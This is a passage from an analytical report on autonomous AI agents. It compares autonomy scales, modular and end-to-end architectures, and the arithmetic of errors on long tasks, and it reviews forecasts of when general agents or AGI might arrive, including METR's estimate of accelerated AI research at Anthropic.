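| Puzzle-game agents | Search in a self-written simulator | Agent infers the goal | Efficient | Simple | For one game | Model from the agent, score from the game | A whole game | Small, predictable games |
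| Software and research agents | Written plans | Tests, proof checkers | Cheap and frequent | Good on computers | Notes, for one job | Training data, people's tests | Hours | Widest |

The times that systems worked without human help are the least certain entries, because developers seldom publish how often people step in. Waymo, for example, doesn't report how often its cars ask remote workers for advice. The 13-hour figure comes from a robot that made only espresso. The entry for a laboratory is about a day because a batch of protein mixtures takes roughly that long, and staff then have to unload it. Teams of software agents have worked for 11 days, but with a researcher directing them.

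Some other entries are also debatable. A chess engine's search counts as exploration only in the looser sense used in computing, and puzzle-game agents infer a goal that a designer chose.

### Comparing the table with published scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy from A.0 to A.5 and generality from G.0 to G.5. They give AlphaGo A.3 and G.1, a Waymo car A.4 and G.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools A.3 and G.3. The three systems rank in the same order on generality as in the last column of the table.

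The autonomy ratings fit less well. AlphaGo plays a whole game alone, but it scores no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Level A.4 describes a system that performs all tasks itself in certain circumstances, which seems to include a Go program during a game. Waymo's cars also depend on people, who map the streets and answer requests for help. The rating therefore depends on which supporting jobs count as part of the task.

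*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer. Developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability, so a highly capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Chat assistants generally worked at levels 1 to 3, waiting for the user after each set of actions. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five gave users no easy way to intervene before the task ended. Agents that companies had set up to respond to events, such as a new email, often ran at levels 3 to 5. The ratings come from public documents, not tests, so they measure how much freedom developers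 allow, which may be more than the agents can handle.

Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This seems to contradict the level 5 ratings, but the definitions differ. An agent reaches Feng and colleagues' level 5 if the user only watches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight, and none of the eight kinds of system does that.

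Many companies allow their agents little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build and run agents, found that 68% of the deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have improved a good deal since then, but everyday use can lag far behind the longest demonstrations.

### Modules joined by engineers

Systems can combine the same abilities in different ways. In the oldest design, engineers build a separate module for each function and write the connections between them. Remote Agent, Perseverance, most automated laboratories, and telescope schedulers such as Rubin's work this way. Stockfish does too, although one of its modules is now a neural network.

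Engineers can test or replace one module without rebuilding the rest, and they can inspect what passes between modules. But information can be lost between modules. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes how driving modules filter their results before passing them on. Suppose a car's perception module reports only objects that it rates at least 50% likely to be real. If it rates a half-hidden pedestrian at 40%, the planner receives no information about the pedestrian, even though it would have slowed the car for a much lower probability.

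Separately trained modules can also have mismatched objectives. A perception module that learns to label every object equally well will give as much weight to parked cars that don't affect the route as to objects that do. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) names another drawback, the work of developing and maintaining the connections between modules. Five modules have 10 possible connections, and 20 modules have 190. The self-driving industry's early practice was to use a separate module for each small job. Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and has moved to fewer, larger models.

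### One network trained end to end

A single network can instead learn to turn observations directly into actions. The network that ran the Blanco telescope and a trained Dreamer policy both come close to this design. The robot model π0.7 partly follows it, because one network turns images into movements while others choose the subtasks and generate images of the goals.

According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), end-to-end designs reduce information loss, mismatched objectives and errors that build up from module to module. But they are also harder to interpret, which makes them harder to debug and to guarantee safe. When the Blanco telescope's network stayed too long with targets that were sinking in the sky, engineers had no single weight they could adjust, like the weight on slewing time in Rubin's scheduler.

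Waymo's design falls between modular and end-to-end systems, because a separate program checks the output of networks trained end to end. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an earlier research prototype, EMMA, mapped camera data directly to driving paths but had poor spatial reasoning and needed too much computing power. The current design keeps some of the benefits of modules, but Waymo has to maintain the checking program.

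### A general model that builds its own tools

A language model can write software to do tasks it does badly itself. For example, the puzzle-game agents write simulators, software agents write tests, and AutoDNA's agents write the code that runs their laboratory.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that language models often lack tactical foresight when they choose moves directly. The researchers instead had a model write a Python simulator of a game from its description and some recorded play, and a conventional search program used the simulator to plan. The combination outperformed a leading reasoning model in various two-player games, including some the researchers invented.

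In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a program to block illegal moves and improve it using feedback from the game. The programs stopped every illegal move in 145 text games, and with their help the small model outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 single-player games, the small model wrote a complete policy as code, which played without any language model and earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2.

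This design can handle a wide range of tasks because engineers don't have to foresee which tools each one will need. But the tools are only as reliable as the model's means of checking them. The games gave immediate feedback on each illegal move, but in an unfamiliar setting, as Rodionov points out, an agent can test its simulator only against what it has already observed.

### Patterns and their exceptions

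Autonomy has usually come first where a system could practise in a simulator or check its results with a verifier, as in chess and software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the agents of early 2025 still struggled without clear feedback. Remote Agent is a partial exception, because its ground tests missed a deadlock that later occurred in flight, and because NASA also had slow communication as a reason to try it. A simulator is not enough for robots, whose high scores in simulated tests can collapse when someone moves an object.

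Systems explore most where a mistake does little harm and takes little work to notice and undo, as with a wasted well in a laboratory or a lost move in a puzzle. Perseverance's attempts on the slippery hill are an exception, but engineers limited the risk by studying each one before choosing the next. The laundry-folding robots explore very little, even though a crumpled shirt does no harm, partly because a person has to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

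Most of the systems learn before use and hardly at all during it. Automated laboratories and puzzle-game agents are the clearest exceptions, but what they learn has little use beyond the task at hand, because results about yeast don't help with a battery material and an agent's notes usually disappear after the game. Companies often don't train models further before using them, either. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports a survey in which 70% of teams used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights.

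Strong components can also work badly together. Leela's network sometimes finds the winning move and then discards it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a third-place entry that could generate several candidate actions, score them and choose between them, but whose best run had all these extra features switched off.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a simulator of Connect Four that passed every prediction test. A search program using the simulator to plan moves won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves. But the paper also argues that a simulator can predict accurately and still lead to losses. One possible reason is that search selects the moves with the highest predicted value. If the simulator is wrong about one position in 1,000, a search of 10,000 positions will meet about ten errors, and it will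 favor moves that lead to any that look like easy wins.

Few AI systems can do many kinds of tasks reliably. Waymo's cars are reliable enough to carry passengers, but they only drive. Language-model agents attempt almost any computer task but often need correction. The best counterexample is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize puzzle games it had not seen before, though the games are small and their rules never vary.

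Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. For one measure, they ran each task several times and averaged (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. If two agents each succeed half the time, one that always completes the same half of the tasks scores 1, and one with a 50% chance on every task scores 0. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. The models tested are older than Astra, so the gap between ability and reliability may have narrowed.

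### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task, then its chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. An agent with 99% success per step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% success per step does so about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent can complete with probability *s*:

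H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, this task length, H, rises to about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons and found that the results fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. The fit suggested that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

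### Catching and repairing errors

An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter as much as its accuracy. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps and never recovers has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and repairs 90% of its errors in time, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to about 90%. If it notices and repairs half of them, the chance is 61%. A software agent can often reach the higher figure by running tests after every edit, but a robot that breaks a glass may notice immediately and still be unable to repair it.

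Another method is to repeat each step and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept asking language models for the next move until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each answer has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 100 steps to 99%. Requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance of completing a million steps and takes only about four answers per step.

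Meyerson and colleagues used the method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs, in more than a million steps without an error. Each call to a model handled one move and included only the information needed for that move. The researchers had defined the steps in advance, so the system carried them out but did almost no planning. Most real projects don't come already divided into small steps with answers that a program can compare.

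Voting also fails if the model is usually wrong in the same way. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, requiring a four-vote lead cuts the right answer's chance of winning to 16%. The researchers therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often signal confused reasoning that could affect several votes at once.

### Why real errors are not independent

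An early mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best model that answered without any reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

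Reasoning models can also do worse on the same first steps when a task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found this in all four of its experiments, which used two open reasoning models and compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. An agent's accuracy on short tasks may therefore overstate its accuracy at the start of a long one.

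Differences in difficulty between tasks can make errors seem rarer as work goes on. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failure per step on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. It would complete about 46% of tasks with 100 steps and 41% of tasks with 200. If the chance of failure per step were the same for all tasks, an agent that completed 46% of the 100-step tasks would complete only 21% (46% squared) of the 200-step tasks. The agent's failure rate seems to fall during a task because the harder tasks mostly fail early, leaving the easier ones.

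In a February 2026 correction, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found that every model's failure rate falls during a task. But Zhao shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves even if the failure rate were constant within each task. Repeating the same tasks and checking progress partway through would help distinguish the two explanations.

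The shape of the curve matters most for work that has to succeed nearly every time. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's results about equally well, but one gives a 99% time horizon a twentieth as long as the other.

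## What the cases say about when general agents could exist

Almost every ability that a general agent needs already works in some machine. Chess engines plan, automated laboratories explore, Waymo's cars carry out their plans among people, and puzzle-game agents work out goals that nobody has explained to them. Some people infer that general agents must be close. Written out, the argument has three premises:

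1. Each ability that a general autonomous agent needs already works well in at least one system.
2. Joining these abilities in one system is easier than inventing them was.
3. Companies have the money and the motive to join them.

If all three premises are true, general agents could exist within a few years. Few people dispute the third. The first is nearly true, although no system yet retains what it learns during use across many kinds of task. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the second. Someone might be 90% sure of the first premise and 95% sure of the third, and treat all three as independent. If they are 80% sure of the second, they should be about 68% sure that all three are true. If they are 20% sure of the second, they should be about 17% sure.

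### Joining and inventing

Stockfish's search needs a program that gives the exact result of every move and a network that can score any position. Engineers could reuse the search algorithm in a kitchen, but somebody would still have to produce a model of kitchens and a way to score the state of one, so much of the work of joining existing systems is inventing new parts. Words like "planning" can hide this work because they suggest a part that engineers could take out of one machine and fit into another, which is partly why the second premise sounds plausible.

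Moving from a demonstration to a public service can also be slow. Cars could perceive, plan and steer on mock city streets in 2007, but the first public driverless taxi service opened 13 years later.

The best evidence for the premise is that language models now do some of the joining themselves. Agents in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games wrote their own simulators and planned with them, without an engineer having built a planner for those games. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% between March and September 2026. However, these agents always found out whether they had succeeded, while a general agent would often have to judge that for itself.

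### Forecasts of two or three years

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein test" that almost no human would pass, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

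His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said in September 2026 that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern".

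Heads of AI companies have a fairly good recent forecasting record, even though they have an interest in being optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the speed of progress the most. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

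If the wait in Hassabis's forecast stretched by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But that proportion comes from near-term forecasts and may not hold for a milestone as large and vague as AGI.

Hassabis thinks some parts of a general agent are still missing. He has named continual learning and long-term memory among the abilities that need work, so his view is fairly close to that of some people who expect a longer wait.

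### Agents that learn on the job

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is using up what it can learn from human data. They expect the next advances to come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Such an agent's experience would continue for months or years instead of being split into short conversations. Its rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer.

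Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. But AlphaProof had a proof checker, and everyday work has no test as strict. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could state a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system could learn from their feedback which measurements to reward. People would still supply part of the score. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues learning from experience.

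The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more practical version of the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each have to leave after one mistake. The teacher can only write notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thinks no notes would be good enough, and that employers face the same problem with a model whose weights never change. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does while working. In December 2025 he expected early versions of this ability within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

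This problem is more serious for jobs where less of the knowledge can be written in notes. A coding agent can write down that a clinic's emails add an extra hour, and the next agent can use the note at once. It is much harder to write down how a reed feels, or how to sense that a client is about to lose patience.

Developers can also get around the problem by replacing the model. Suppose a new employee needs correcting on 30% of tasks in the first month and 5% by the sixth, while an agent needs correcting on 15% throughout. The agent is better at first but worse from the fifth month on. If a new model every six months cuts the agent's errors by a third, its rate falls to 10%, then 6.7%, then 4.4%, so after 18 months it matches the employee without having learned anything about the workplace. This works only if the errors come from general weakness, because a better model will keep making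 errors that come from not knowing how this particular office does things.

Patel adds that solving continual learning could cause a sudden jump, because copies of one model could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learned. The lack of continual learning is therefore a reason to expect general agents later, but not to expect slow progress once they arrive.

### A model of the physical world

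Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for machines that act in the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build an alternative. One of his arguments is that text is too narrow a source for common sense. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

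Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a world model that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every pixel. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model trained to do so will waste much of its computation.

Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from 62 hours of robot recordings that taught it the effects of actions. To do a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal and searches for the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that minimise

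‖ P(z, a₁, …, aₙ) − z_goal ‖

Here *z* is the network's summary of the current camera image, P predicts the summary after the actions, and z_goal is the summary of the goal picture. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again. In laboratories not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

V-JEPA 2 comes closer to true planning than the robot model π0.7, because it compares several possible futures while π0.7 generates a picture of only one. But V-JEPA 2 picks up objects, which is far easier than folding a shirt, as π0.7 can do, and π0.7 was developed from the kind of network that LeCun considers inadequate. DreamZero's results on unfamiliar tasks support part of his view, because they suggest that learning to predict video helps robots. However, DreamZero predicts images, which he considers wasteful.

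Even if LeCun is right about robots, language models might still produce a general agent for work done on computers.

### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, thinks that people confuse several kinds of progress. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, gives each its own pace:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
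- Hype can build up in months.
- Large-scale use typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use.

His main example is the self-driving car. He saw a talk about one on a freeway near Munich in 1987, rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012, and took a Waymo in San Francisco just before he wrote the essay. The Waymo dropped him off in the wrong place after more than 20 minutes with customer support.

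Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He now predicts that humanoid robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He does expect useful robots. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2026), he predicts that the meaning of "humanoid robot" will drift, as the meaning of "self-driving car" did. A company could then announce success with a machine unlike the one it first promised.

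A reader commented on the August essay that technology cycles are getting shorter, and Brooks replied that there is no reason to assume this time is different. Two examples give some reason to think it is. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 to more than half a million in three and a half years, and researchers at OpenAI rely heavily on agents that barely existed in early 2024. However, neither example is adoption on the scale Brooks has in mind.

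Most of his argument is about how soon agents will be widely used, so it doesn't conflict with Legg's forecast. A general agent could exist in a laboratory in 2028 and still be rare in 2045. Only his first time scale, the 10 to 20 years from a new idea to a solid demonstration, affects when such an agent could exist, and only if the agent needs a new idea. If that idea is something like LeCun's 2022 proposal, the demonstration would come between 2032 and 2042.

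### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the early dates is the pace of recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

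Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

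Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A wide range is expected because a scale made by merging benchmarks has no natural unit, and spacing the scores differently changes the ratio. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

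METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI assistance. It thinks other factors played a larger part in the initial acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. However, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it had not set out to confirm a belief it already held. The scores of unreleased models make it much less likely that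 there was only a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that this could explain the results of the public models alone.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

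The first step separates software from hardware. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose computing power and methods had each contributed one unit of growth a year. For total growth to double from two units a year to four while hardware still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

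The second step separates researchers from their experiments. In a simple economic model,

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Without more computing power, labour has to increase fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it.

The third step accounts for researchers finding the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder, so Cotra's best guess rises to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

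The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the square root assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had an exponent of ⅔ instead of ½, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times the labour, and with an exponent of ⅓ it would take 27 times. People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but self-reports are still unreliable.

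The larger disagreement is about whether progress would then keep speeding up. Suppose an amount of progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and making it doubles the speed of research again. The next block of progress of that size would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, so the whole series would take only a year. But if each block needs twice as much research as the one before, every block takes six months and progress never speeds up further. According to Cotra's subtitle, naively extrapolating the compounding case gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

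### Why robots may gain less

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program can usually score. Robots also require some development in real time.

Suppose a new robot model takes three months of coding and analysis and nine months of collecting recordings and testing robots. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 9.3 months instead of 12, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.33 times. The same limit applies to laboratories. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse each round of protein experiments, but the whole project took six months.

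AI could get around this limit by improving simulators or video models so that robots need less physical practice. In the example, halving the nine months would nearly double the overall speed-up, to 2.5. Faster research, as well as more time and money, could therefore help solve the shortage of robot data. So far there is no measurement for robots like METR's for Anthropic.

### Work that nobody can score quickly

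According to Newsroom America, the central question raised by METR's latest results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent reliability, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at hard-to-check tasks and still improve at them quickly. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including on a test of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and estimates that hard-to-check tasks are only a couple of years behind. In his view, tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to the rest. Researchers might also find more efficient learning methods, and that search is probably checkable too.

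Naam reads the evidence differently. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI is 16 minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times as long, and the forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is 111 times as long.

These positions are closer than they look. Kinniment and colleagues' update reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its tasks. At that rate, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months, to close, which is about the delay Todd expects. The main disagreement is over how fast performance on messy work is growing. Naam finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

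Moving from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about 7.2 doublings. The growth rate makes a difference of several years:

| Doubling time for real work | 80% success on week-long tasks |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | End of 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2031 |
| 12 months | Early 2034 |

A few months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which row is right. Todd also concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Research taste matters a lot for a general agent, because it has to decide what is worth trying without a score to guide it.

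### Forecasts for different milestones

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the 20 April to 11 May 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

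| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Todd, November 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of AI research at Anthropic | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
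| Patel, June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Deployed robot hands close to human dexterity | Not by 2036 |

The panel's median dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they are earlier than its overall forecast implies. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it arrives this century. If it does, the experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

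The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It expected the best model's 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, although some estimates for current models already exceed that. Forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too cautious, while Brooks, a known sceptic, was slightly too optimistic about machines in the physical world.

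### Why an average would mean nothing

Legg's date and the experts' 2050 refer to different milestones, so combining them into a date of about 2039 wouldn't predict either one. The panel's milestone, a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly everything, can't arrive before Legg's, because such a system can also do what people typically do. One person could consistently expect Minimal AGI in 2027, an AI that outperforms top professionals in 2040, and general agreement about it in 2045.

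The figures also differ in kind. Legg gave a probability, OpenAI set a target, and the panel's median leaves out the possibility that the milestone never arrives this century, because that outcome has no year to include.

FutureSearch ran into these problems when it charted the forecasts of several AI researchers. It applied one definition to all of them, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some. The researchers also gave different kinds of uncertainty range, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* relies on guesses at comparable ones. The chart is still useful for seeing whether each person's forecast moved earlier or later.

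Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to compare over time. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group moved its dates slightly earlier over the summer.

A general autonomous agent differs from all of these milestones. It could arrive before the panel's AGI, because it wouldn't have to beat top professionals. It could also arrive well after Minimal AGI, because it would have to work in unfamiliar settings without people's help.

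### Observations that would favour one position

Several measurements over the next two or three years could separate these positions:

- **Corrections over time.** An employer could keep the same model in one job for six months and count how often people correct it. If the rate falls as fast as a new employee's, Patel's objection loses most of its force. If it falls only when a new model arrives, he is right about what is missing, though replacement might still be good enough.
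- **Growth on real work.** If OpenAI's agents double the length of real tasks they complete every four months or so through 2027, Todd's view gains. If the doubling time is closer to a year, Naam's does.
- **Acceleration outside Anthropic.** Similar speed-ups at other companies, on tests chosen in advance, would strengthen METR's finding. If Anthropic's pace rises well above twice the old rate, compounding becomes more plausible, while a steady doubling would suggest that harder problems are absorbing the extra research.
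- **Robots in unseen rooms.** Independent evaluators could give every model the same amount of robot data and then invent new tasks. A clear win for models that predict abstract summaries would favour LeCun over developers who start from language models or generate video.
- **Interventions per hour.** Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless cars are profitable, and the same is probably true of household robots. Thousands of robots doing varied chores in customers' homes by 2030, with remote operators rarely taking over, would be strong evidence against his time scales.
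- **A new setting with no score.** The most direct test of the second premise would put one agent into several unfamiliar settings with chance, hidden information and lasting consequences, and have people check its judgement of its own success only at the end. If engineers had to rebuild the harness for each setting, joining the abilities would still be their job.
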